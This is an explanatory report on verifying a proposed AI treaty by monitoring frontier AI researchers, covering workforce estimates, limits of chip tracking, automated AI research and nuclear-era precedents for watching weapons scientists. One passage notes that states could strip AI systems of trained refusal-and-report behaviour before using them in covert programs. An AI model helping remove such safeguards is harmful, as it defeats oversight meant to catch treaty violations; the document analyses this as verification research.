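# Monitoring frontier AI researchers to verify an AI treaty

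## What would a treaty verifier want to learn about AI researchers?

Monitoring AI researchers is a proposed way to check whether states obey a treaty limiting advanced AI. Building the most capable models takes rare skills as well as rare hardware, so a state secretly breaking the treaty would need people with those skills. Those people leave traces, talk to colleagues and sometimes object to what their employer is doing. A verifier, the state or international body that checks compliance, could try to learn from them what satellites and chip records do not show. No such treaty is in force, though researchers have drafted provisions for one.

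Frontier training means training the most capable general-purpose AI models. Thousands of specialized chips run for weeks or months, adjusting a neural network's internal numbers until it predicts an enormous quantity of text and other data well. Further training produces a model that can hold a conversation, write software or carry out a long task by itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) names three main drivers of progress: compute, the computing power developers use to train or run models; data, the material models learn from; and algorithms, the methods of training. A better algorithm gets more capability out of the same chips and data.

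A verifier would also want to know about skilled people, because they devise the algorithms and decide how to use the compute. Part of their ability is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practicing and working with others and cannot fully learn from written instructions. Assembling a team that can keep a training run on ten thousand chips from failing is usually harder for a state than copying a published paper, which takes minutes.

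### What a treaty might limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and want to postpone superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades, so their draft is strict. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and sit on its executive council, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification.

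The draft measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that chips perform. States would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The ban would therefore cover models well behind today's best.

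States could check such a limit by tracking chips, since frontier developers need thousands of them and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Under the draft, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would first locate existing chips using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power-consumption data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of a suspected site, requested by another treaty party). The coalition would then track new chips from the factory onward. Any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept in a monitored facility, where inspectors would determine whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones.

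The H100 is a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100-equivalent is the amount of another chip that delivers the same computing performance, so a verifier can count different chips in one unit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a university department or a small company could afford enough chips to reach the draft's limit.

### Where chip tracking falls short

A state might hide chips by holding back some that it bought before the treaty, diverting shipments, or making its own and underreporting the output. A verifier could also know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips to cover overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A list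 of every chip in those data centers would not have shown who was renting them. Under the draft agreement, inspectors could find out who was using the chips only at facilities that states had declared.

A harder problem is that much valuable research needs few chips. Scher reports a result from Barnett (2025), which investigated how much compute researchers used to develop the algorithmic innovations in two 2024 models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of the innovations took less than 8 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10^21 FLOP in total. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

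An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. Eight of them, at 40 percent of that peak, would perform 10^21 operations in less than four days. They would need about ten years to reach the prohibited 10^24, and a cluster at the draft's 16-chip limit would need about five. The chip rule is thus a serious obstacle to training a large model in an unmonitored room, but almost no obstacle to the kind of experiment that produced half of Barnett's innovations. Scher and colleagues therefore add limits on research to their agreement. From here on, "restricted research" means AI research that a treaty would ban or place under supervision.

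Many ideas that do well in small experiments stop helping in large ones, so Barnett's finding does not show that eight chips are enough to advance the frontier. Scher cites the Google researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer for this observation. He also cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that several of the most consequential innovations differ in how much they help small and large training runs. Someone with a promising idea has to test it at increasing scale, and the larger tests are easier to detect. Meta and DeepSeek had the chips to run such tests. How tightly compute limits AI research overall is unsettled, and Scher notes that published findings differ.

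A covert program is AI development that a state carries out or permits in breach of a treaty and hides from the verifier. Such a program could spread small experiments over ordinary offices and save its hidden data center for a few decisive runs. A verifier tracking chips would then have one site to find, perhaps a well-protected one, while the people involved would be working in many places for months or years. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development, few enough for a verifier to consider monitoring them directly.

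### Whom the verifier would watch, and for what

What a verifier needs to know depends on who is cheating. Scher considers three kinds of violator. The first is a state that runs a secret project with competent security and perhaps secret data centers. The verifier does not know that there is anything to inspect, so it would want to learn whether people with the right skills have left their usual work without explanation, who employs them now, and whether any official, technician or relative has seen something inconsistent with what the state has declared.

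A verifier would know where an established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek has its offices and could obtain the names of its staff. Scher describes such companies as generally law-abiding, and under a treaty they could continue serving their existing models. But permitted and banned work look alike from outside and require the same expertise. A verifier would therefore want to learn which experiments the employees run, what code they write, and whether any team has a purpose that its colleagues cannot explain.

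The remaining group is rogue academics and other researchers with few resources. Scher expects them to progress slowly if at all, unless one of them finds a new approach to AI that needs far less compute. Nobody can confidently list these people in advance. But some of them would act from conviction and might publish their results or organize events, so verifiers could identify part of this group by reading the open literature, without intruding much on anyone's privacy.

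A government may monitor researchers to deter them from joining a covert program, as well as to detect violations. Scher guesses that if states made restricted research a crime, total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative and sensitive to how credible enforcement is. Such a drop seems most plausible among companies and independent researchers, who would risk prison and lose their investors. Researchers whose own government has ordered the work and will protect them have much less to fear from its courts.

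Monitoring can also help keep experts in permitted work. A verifier that knows which specialists have lost their jobs under a treaty can help them find new work, as Western governments tried to do for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Such an employment program depends on researchers who are willing to give their names. By contrast, an intelligence service that wants to detect a covert program has reason to watch secretly, and deterrence works only on people who believe that someone may be watching.

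A verifier could get researchers' names from a register or a watch list. A register is a list of researchers that a state declares to the verifier under a treaty. Scher expects an agreement to require high-risk organizations and individuals to declare themselves and accept monitoring, which would supply the entries. An intelligence service compiles a watch list without the consent of the researchers' state. The register gives the verifier an agreed basis for contacting people, and anyone who knows of an entry can ask for it to be corrected. However, a cheating state will leave out the specialists it has moved into a covert program. A watch list can include those specialists, but it can also include the wrong people, who can't object because they don't know they are on it.

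The two lists are most useful when compared. Suppose an intelligence service has followed a specialist in large training runs for years through publications and conference talks, and the specialist's state then omits the name from its register. The specialist may have retired, emigrated or changed fields, so the omission proves nothing, but it gives the verifier a specific question to ask the state.

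### How the proposal developed

Early work on verifying AI agreements treated people as one source of information among many. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examined ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs and data centers, including whistleblowers, remote sensing, energy monitoring and inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) gave people more weight. Of its six largely independent layers of verification, three use hardware and three are personnel-based, meaning they check compliance through people, by whistleblowing, interviews or intelligence.

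Both of those studies dealt with large-scale AI development, where there are many chips to monitor. In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed restricting research as well. Verifiers could not rely mainly on monitoring chips to check compliance with that part of the agreement, so they proposed using interviews and whistleblowers. Scher's June 2026 paper catalogs 28 mechanisms for verifying research restrictions.

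Eight of the 28 mechanisms concern covert projects, and nearly all of these rely on people. Scher ranks whistleblowers first, followed by intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and officials, and international search warrants. Polygraphs and sting operations rank last. Twelve mechanisms, including resident auditors and AI systems that review research code, apply to organizations that have declared themselves. Five deal with the use of declared chips, and three aim to prevent the development or spread of AI systems and methods that could advance AI research. These three matter because AI systems already do part of AI research and may come to do most of it, which would make human researchers a less reliable sign of such research.

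The catalog lists options, and nobody has tried most of them on AI research. Scher ranked them by informally weighing drawbacks such as lost privacy against likely effectiveness. Five of the entries, including public orders from leaders to comply, are not verification in the usual sense. Scher warns that some mechanisms are not ready for use and others may turn out to be undesirable.

### Where diplomacy stands

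Governments are discussing something much smaller. The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to open new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They held the first dialogue in September during trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington without reaching a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*. Both governments did announce a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Their two statements, reproduced in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), set the next exchange for November.

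Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two sides scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

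None of these commitments limits frontier training or restricts research, so a verifier would not yet have anything to check about researchers. Trump's position is unclear. VOA reported his statement that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both want regulations. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks that the modest results of September may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

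Even the incident channel would require some new disclosure. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents at home, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Such reports would cover accidents and attacks, but not what each country's researchers were working on.

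## How many people does frontier training need, and for how long will it need them?

Published estimates of the number of people who matter to frontier training range from fewer than 150 to tens of millions. The low figures cover people who could lead a training run, and the high ones include anyone with basic AI skills. A verifier would have to choose which group to watch. Inspectors could interview 150 people in a few weeks, but a covert program could easily hire someone outside that group.

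### From 150 people to tens of millions

The smallest figure comes from David Luan, who led research and engineering at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, while its teams built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and later ran Amazon's lab for artificial general intelligence. According to Scher and colleagues, he said in a 2025 interview that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the huge computing budget a frontier model requires. Luan had hired such people and competed for them, so his guess deserves some weight. But it is one executive's guess, without a list of names, and it covers only people fit to take charge of a training run, which also needs many others.

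Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have "on the order of 5,000" technical staff. They started from the 2,708 names that developers credited on six models: 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Their estimate is higher than this count because Anthropic and xAI publish no comparable lists and other companies may also have capable staff.

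Nearly half of that total, about 2,300 people, is an allowance for companies whose staff nobody counted. The rest is also uncertain because each list covers a single model from 2024 or 2025 and leaves out colleagues who were working on something else. The real number could be well above 5,000.

A larger group is the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, a number for which Scher and colleagues give no source. Attendees include students, recruiters and academics whose work has little to do with large models, and anyone who attends two conferences may be counted twice. The figure is a poor guide to how many people can build a frontier model today. It is more useful as a rough estimate of the pool from which a covert program could recruit, since many attendees read the research literature and run their own experiments.

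If a treaty also restricted research on chips, the verifier might want to monitor hardware specialists. Ten of the most relevant hardware companies together employ 896,000 people, but more than half of them work for Samsung and Huawei, which also make many other products. Scher and colleagues think there may be only a few thousand crucial chip researchers. They suggest that states could monitor the manufacturers instead of individuals, because nobody can set up an advanced chip factory without equipment and materials from many other companies.

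The widest group is everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI, which Scher and colleagues estimate at millions or tens of millions of people. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, had 8 million users in April 2025. About 4.8 million students have taken Andrew Ng's online machine learning course. Most of these people could not contribute to a frontier model without years of further practice.

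The cost of monitoring would depend largely on which group is monitored. If inspectors worked 250 days a year and interviewed everyone annually, a register of 5,000 people would require 20 interviews a day. A register of 70,000 would require 280 a day, mostly with people who have never trained a large model.

### What contributor lists count

A verifier could try to narrow the group to core contributors, the people a developer's paper names as central to building a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts core contributors and all contributors for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) gives both numbers for DeepSeek-R1, but only totals for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o1. Scher and colleagues give totals for three 2025 models, GPT-5, Qwen3 and Kimi K2.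 A dash means the study gives no separate number of core contributors.

| Model | Developer | Core contributors | All credited people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 | Meta (US) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini | Google DeepMind (US) | 712 | 1,254 |
| o1 | OpenAI (US) | – | 265 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | – | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | – | 197 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 18 | 194 |
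| Qwen3 | Alibaba (China) | – | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI (China) | – | 168 |

Google named 57 percent of Gemini's contributors as core, and DeepSeek named 9 percent of R1's. The two companies probably mean different things by the word, since it is hard to believe that Gemini needed forty times as many central people as R1. Baker and colleagues warn that developers do not define these categories consistently. A treaty that required states to register their "core contributors" would therefore let each developer decide how many names to submit.

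The totals depend on the counting method. Baker and colleagues counted 529 names for Llama 3, while Scher and colleagues counted 559, perhaps because Baker's team left out external collaborators.

The number of credited authors is also larger than the minimum needed to build the model. Of the 197 people credited on DeepSeek-V3, 148 worked in research and engineering. Most of the others labeled data or handled business and compliance, and a covert program could do without some of them. A large company also credits people who made the model safer to release or easier to sell, work that a secret military project might skip.

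However, contributor lists omit people whom any large training run needs. The GPT-4 numbers exclude Microsoft's staff, although OpenAI thanked Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, for designing and managing the infrastructure. Baker and colleagues add that the lists probably leave out suppliers' employees and the people who build and maintain data centers. These people may know nothing about training methods, but they could tell a verifier that a building full of chips exists.

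Who gets credited as an author also changes with company policy. DeepSeek's first paper listed 86 authors and acknowledged 53 other people in data annotation, design, business and compliance. Later DeepSeek papers listed 40 of those 53 as authors. A verifier who compared only the author lists might have concluded that DeepSeek had hired 40 new specialists.

Nobody has published a minimum team size. The Chinese lists suggest that a developer can produce a model close to the frontier with fewer than 200 credited people, including some who do no research. A covert program that reused methods its members already knew might need even fewer, because it could skip the experiments that had failed. But it would also need guards, security staff, and people to run the hidden data center.

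DeepSeek's papers also suggest a smaller group that stays together. Zegart and Johnston found that 31 people had contributed to all five of the company's papers published between January 2024 and February 2025, and that nearly all of them worked in research and engineering. Their update (Hoover Institution, 2026) adds papers from December 2025 and April 2026. The number of authors had grown from 223 to 356, but 31 people still appeared on every paper.

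A verifier could follow a stable team like this relatively easily, and its members' sudden absence from the company's work would be easy to notice. However, a name on every paper shows only that someone stayed, and the work may not have depended on them.

### What the scarce people do

Planning a training run starts with dividing a fixed amount of compute between the size of the model and the amount of data. A common approximation is

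C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D the number of tokens (the word fragments that the model reads). With 10^24 operations, a team could train a model of 90 billion parameters on about 1.9 trillion tokens, or a model of 30 billion parameters on about 5.6 trillion. Both plans cost the same to carry out, but one may produce a considerably better model.

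To choose between options for a large training run, researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve that relates model size and amount of data to error, and extend the curve to the size they want. If the largest test used 10^21 operations and the full run will use 10^24, they are extrapolating by a factor of a thousand. The best settings, such as how strongly each batch of data adjusts the parameters, can change as models get larger. An experienced planner knows which settings tend to change and tests those first.

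Once the run begins, the team has to keep thousands of chips working together. If each chip broke down once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have five or six breakdowns a day. The chips usually exchange results after every training step, so one stalled chip can hold up all the others. Software can often find a failed chip, replace it with a spare and restart the run from the last saved copy of the model.

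Faults that do not stop the run are harder to deal with. A chip may return slightly wrong numbers, or the model's error may suddenly rise for no obvious reason. The cause could be bad data, a programming mistake, accumulated rounding errors or a faulty cable. An engineer who has seen the pattern before may find the cause within an hour, while a newcomer might occupy the whole cluster for days testing one explanation after another.

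Researchers must also judge which small experiments are worth repeating at large scale. Many ideas stop working when scaled up, so a team with fifty promising ideas and enough compute to test five needs someone who can pick well. Published papers are a poor guide because researchers seldom write up the ideas that failed. A covert program with one hidden data center would depend on this judgment even more than a company does, because it could run few large tests and each failed one would add weeks in which somebody might notice the site.

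In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* (Heath, 2025), Luan says that a frontier lab's job is to build a "factory" that repeatedly turns out better models, by which he means the systems, processes and infrastructure behind them. Part of a lab's know-how is therefore in its software, its records of earlier runs and its routines, as well as in its people.

A state that ran a covert program inside an existing company would have the company's software and records from the first day. If it moved the same researchers to a new institute, it would have to copy or rebuild the software and records. A verifier who counted only researchers would rate the two programs as equally capable.

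### How quickly newcomers learn

Monitoring experienced people works best if a state cannot easily replace them. DeepSeek is the most useful test case, because it reached the frontier quickly and published the names of its staff. The company was about two years old when it released R1 in January 2025. More than half of its authors whose careers are known had never held a post outside China, so they had not learned their skills in an American lab.

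This is good evidence against the strongest view of tacit knowledge, that people can learn to train frontier models only by working beside those who have already done it. DeepSeek's staff learned enough from published papers, open models and their own experiments. But they could also build on the resources of High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek, which already had engineers and a large stock of chips. Zegart and Johnston also note that outside experts put DeepSeek's real computing costs at close to half a billion dollars. The often-quoted $6 million covered only V3's final training run.

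Zegart and Johnston dispute press accounts that described DeepSeek's team as young and untested. The 211 authors they could profile had published an average of 61 works each, with a median of 249 citations. The median was 501 citations for the 31 people on all five papers, compared with 338 for the people credited on OpenAI's o1 system card. By academic standards, this core group had more experience than the press accounts suggested.

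Citations are a weak measure of the skills in question, though. They depend on publishing, which some frontier companies discourage, and don't show who can keep a large cluster running. They also lag behind the work. The update found that the median citation count for all DeepSeek authors had risen from 249 to 681 in about a year, partly because other researchers were citing the company's 2025 work. An intelligence service that ranked Chinese researchers by citations in early 2024 would have placed many of these people far down its list.

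Employers evidently believe some outsiders can learn quickly. When Amazon was recruiting "a few dozen" people for its AGI lab, it invited candidates from other disciplines, such as physics, as well as experts who had trained leading models. A physicist can already program, handle large datasets and design experiments. No study has directly measured how long such a person takes to become useful, and neither Amazon's advertisement nor the growth in DeepSeek's author pool shows it.

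A treaty would slow this learning. DeepSeek's staff became skilled by training a series of models, and each one gave them practice for the next. If states banned large runs and monitored the big clusters, nobody could lawfully get that practice, and the number of people with recent experience would stop growing. A covert program would have to recruit people who were already experienced when the treaty took effect, or train beginners on chips it was trying to hide. This would make a list of experienced people more useful to a verifier in the treaty's early years. The list would become less useful as people retired or forgot details, and as software took over tasks that once required an expert.

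### Whether a small group is easy to track

Scher and colleagues conclude from their head counts that states may be able to track a significant fraction of the top researchers. But even a small group of people can be hard to track. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI because governments can detect it, measure it and restrict access to it, and because only a few companies produce the most advanced chips.

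Researchers do badly on most of these tests. They are harder to detect than data centers, which draw power and give off heat, because someone designing a training method looks like any other office worker. Their knowledge is also harder to control, since a supplier can refuse to ship chips but nobody can take back what one engineer has taught another. Headcount is a poor measure of capability, as DeepSeek rivaled much larger American teams with fewer than 200 credited contributors. Researchers resemble chips only in how concentrated they are, because most of those with frontier experience work for a few companies.

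Many of them are nevertheless easy to identify. Zegart and Johnston profiled 211 of DeepSeek's 223 authors, or 95 percent, from OpenAlex, an open catalog of research publications. Their scripts collected each author's publications, citations and institutions, going back to 1989. Without any secret sources, they produced something close to a first draft of a register for one of the world's leading AI developers.

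Their data also show how such a list could name the wrong people. The data include Boston Children's Hospital and the pharmaceutical company Otsuka among the 2025 affiliations of DeepSeek's authors, probably because OpenAlex merged the records of different people with the same name. An error like this only slightly distorts an average in a study of talent, but on a watch list it could put a pediatric researcher under surveillance.

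Publication records are also out of date by the time anyone reads them, and people in this field change jobs often. Luan left Amazon in February 2026. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* (2026) reports that Amazon has since closed his lab, which it set up only in December 2024 with several dozen staff. A verifier who had recorded that team would have had to find every member again within two years. Open records also contain much less about Anthropic and xAI, which do not list their contributors, than about DeepSeek. A Chinese verifier relying on published papers would therefore know less about some American developers than an American verifier would about DeepSeek.

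Suppose a covert program needed 148 researchers and engineers, as many as DeepSeek credited on V3. That is about 3 percent of the 5,000 staff that Scher and colleagues estimate. If the state took all of them from one company of DeepSeek's size, hardly anyone would be left to do research, and outsiders would notice within months. If the state took about 15 people from each of ten organizations, the departures would look like ordinary turnover. The state could also leave everyone in their old jobs and secretly give them new work.

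Tracking where people work would therefore catch a rushed program more reliably than a slow one. The group's small size helps a verifier most when inspectors can also ask people what they are working on, because 5,000 interviews a year are feasible but 5 million are not.

### What automated research changes

All of these head counts hold only if people do the research. Frontier companies are trying to automate it, and Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. He argues that once AI systems can do the work, a covert program needs only compute.

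Both leading American developers published claims about their progress in September 2026. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern," meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

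Both companies were assessing their own products and have a commercial interest in the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) provide a small independent check. They gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished conference papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to judge the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers rejected both pieces of research. Two cases cannot settle much, but they fit the companies' own accounts, in which AI systems do more and more of the work while people choose the problems and judge the answers.

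If that pattern continues, a program will need fewer engineers before it needs fewer experienced leaders. A covert program might then consist of a few of the people Luan had in mind, directing AI agents that do work that once took 100 engineers. The verifier would have fewer people to observe, and fewer who might speak out.

The effect on whistleblowing could be large. If each insider independently has a probability p of reporting the program in a given year, the chance that at least one of n insiders does so is

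1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing a secret program within a year, a program of 150 people has a 78 percent chance of exposure in that time, and a program of 20 has an 18 percent chance. The 1 percent figure is only illustrative, and real insiders do not decide independently. Colleagues influence one another, and a state can punish the first to speak as a warning to the rest. A state would also choose its 20 most loyal people, so the smaller program would probably be less likely to be exposed than this calculation suggests.

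Baker and colleagues expect that, even if AI systems could do all the engineering, people might still lead the organization, build and maintain the data centers, and oversee the AI systems. The leaders know what the program is for, but they have the most to lose if it is exposed. An electrician or cooling technician may be more willing to talk to a verifier and can report where the chips are, but may not know whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. Monitoring would thus depend less on AI researchers and more on people who don't appear on contributor lists.

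Baker and colleagues also consider whether AI systems could do part of the whistleblower's job. Developers could train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove this behavior before using the systems, but it would need people to do so, and any of them might tell the verifier. This safeguard would be weak against a program that already had a capable model without such training.

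AI systems are also harder to find than people. A state can copy a model in minutes, and Scher notes that smaller models can run on consumer hardware. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing as it would if an expert left their employer. Scher does see an advantage for verifiers, since closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. But inspectors could do this only where they had access to the chips, which excludes any data center they had failed to find.

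It is uncertain how long human expertise will remain scarce. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. If the early forecasts are right, a treaty negotiated over several years could take effect just as its register of researchers was becoming a poor guide to who could build a frontier model. If the later ones are right, a covert program would still need a sizable human team for a few years after the treaty took effect, and any member of that team might expose it.

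## How were nuclear scientists watched, questioned and paid?

Governments have tried several ways to keep track of weapons scientists since the 1940s. At the end of the Second World War, the Allies captured German scientists and hired many of them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid its weapons scientists to do civilian research. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to question Iraqi scientists in private. All three produced useful information, but the first involved a defeated enemy, the second scientists who urgently needed money, and the third a country facing invasion. The verifier of an AI treaty might not have such conditions.

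### Capture and recruitment in Germany

General Leslie Groves, who directed the American atomic bomb project, set up the Alsos Mission in late 1943 to find out how close Germany was to a bomb. Boris Pash, an army intelligence officer, commanded the mission, and the physicist Samuel Goudsmit led its scientific work. Goudsmit had no part in the bomb project, so he could reveal little about it if the Germans caught him. The mission followed the Allied armies through Italy, France and Germany, and grew to just over 100 people.

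They were looking for a few dozen scientists, many of whom Goudsmit knew personally. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German project, had visited Goudsmit in Michigan in the summer of 1939. In November 1944 Goudsmit found papers in Strasbourg that belonged to Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg's. The papers indicated that Germany had no bomb and had not yet built a working reactor.

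Watching Heisenberg from a distance revealed much less. In December 1944, American intelligence officers sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to hear him lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to shoot Heisenberg if the lecture suggested that a German bomb was close. The lecture was about an unrelated theory, and Berg did not shoot.

In April 1945 the mission reached Haigerloch in southwestern Germany, where Heisenberg's group had built an experimental reactor in a cellar cut into a cliff. The reactor had never sustained a chain reaction. Captured scientists told interrogators where they had hidden materials, and Pash's men dug uranium out of a field and recovered research papers from a cesspool. The mission also prevented other countries from getting nuclear materials. Pash hurried to Haigerloch because French troops were about to occupy the area, and another team removed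 about 1,100 tons of uranium ore from Stassfurt, in the future Soviet zone.

Britain interned ten German scientists, most of whom had worked on uranium, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, from July 1945 to January 1946. British intelligence had hidden microphones in the house. When one of the ten wondered aloud about microphones, Heisenberg laughed and said the British were too old-fashioned for that. The internment also kept the scientists away from French and Soviet recruiters.

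The most revealing conversations followed the news of Hiroshima on 6 August, which several of the men did not believe at first. That evening Heisenberg spoke of needing about a ton of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb. This was many times too much, but eight days later he gave his colleagues a lecture with a far better estimate. Historians still argue over how much he had understood during the war, but the recordings confirmed Goudsmit's conclusion from documents that the Germans had not been close to building a bomb.

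Even unguarded talk needs careful interpretation. Within hours of the news, Weizsäcker suggested that the German physicists had failed because they had not really wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, who had helped discover nuclear fission, said he did not believe this. The men were already working out how to explain themselves to the world, so a listener could not assume that everything they said in private was an accurate account of the past.

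The United States also recruited about 1,600 German specialists between 1945 and 1959, through a program that became known as Operation Paperclip. Most worked on rocketry, aviation and other military technology rather than nuclear research. The best known were Wernher von Braun and his rocket engineers. Recruiters used records kept by Werner Osenberg, a German official who had listed thousands of scientists and assigned them to war research. No foreign intelligence service had a comparable watch list. President Truman's rules excluded anyone who had been more than a nominal Nazi, but officials running the program removed incriminating details from some files.

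Paperclip denied the Soviet Union only some of this expertise. The Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz and other German physicists went to work there in 1945, and in October 1946 Soviet troops put more than 2,000 specialists and their families on trains to the east. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the Germans for their own weapons programs. A state that hired away a rival's AI researchers could likewise weaken the rival's covert program, but it would also gain people it could use in one of its own.

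### Grants for Soviet weapons scientists

By early 1992 Western governments feared that Soviet weapons scientists, whose pay had collapsed, would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq, North Korea or terrorists. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed that year to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which began funding projects in 1994. A similar center in Ukraine followed a year later. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), examined both centers.

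Teams of scientists sent their proposals through their institutes to their own governments, which had to approve each project and certify which team members had senior weapons experience. The funders then chose which projects to support. The US Departments of State, Defense and Energy looked for teams in which at least half the scientists were senior weapons specialists, and checked that the research had no military use. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that would launch several satellites at once because the same technology could launch several warheads. Money was also limited. Of the 148 proposals that the State Department reviewed for a meeting in March 2001, 92 met its criteria and 31 received funding.

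The centers paid scientists directly, tax-free, into their personal bank accounts. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, when the average worker earned about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. In return, their institutes sent financial reports every quarter. Staff from the centers visited each project at least once, compared timesheets with payments and interviewed scientists confidentially. The worst violation the Ukrainian center reported to GAO was by a man who had charged for days he spent in the hospital, and he paid the money back.

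By the end of 2000, the United States had funded 590 projects employing about 9,700 senior weapons scientists, and all the funders together had employed about 21,000. Schweitzer (2012), the ISTC's first executive director, put the number of former weapons scientists who had taken part in its activities at more than 30,000. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* gives a figure of about 76,000, but it covers scientists of all kinds.

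No one knew how many weapons scientists the centers had missed. Center officials estimated that 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists were working when the Soviet Union collapsed, so the 21,000 the centers had reached could have been 28 to 70 percent of the total. The State Department told GAO that the funders had reached about half, but it based this estimate on anecdotal evidence.

### What the grants revealed about scientists' whereabouts

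The centers knew a good deal about what scientists did on funded projects and little about the rest of their time. Most grants were for part-time work. GAO counted the days that 6,544 senior scientists spent on US-funded projects in 2000:

| Days worked in 2000 | Senior scientists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 3,156 | 48% |
| 51 to 100 | 1,773 | 27% |
| 101 to 150 | 961 | 15% |
| 151 to 200 | 447 | 7% |
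| More than 200 | 207 | 3% |

Auditors had no right to ask what the scientists did on their other working days, or after a project ended. The agreements did not forbid weapons work either, so a Russian physicist could spend the spring on reactor safety for the ISTC and the autumn on warheads for his institute. The centers also had to announce their monitoring visits 20 to 35 days ahead, which gave a team time to hide problems.

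The host governments decided which scientists the centers could reach. Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's Ministry of Defense never submitted a proposal, so the State Department had no access to their scientists. The department had the most reason to worry about these scientists because Russia's plans for its biological weapons were unclear. A treaty register would have the same weakness if a state could leave out whole institutes.

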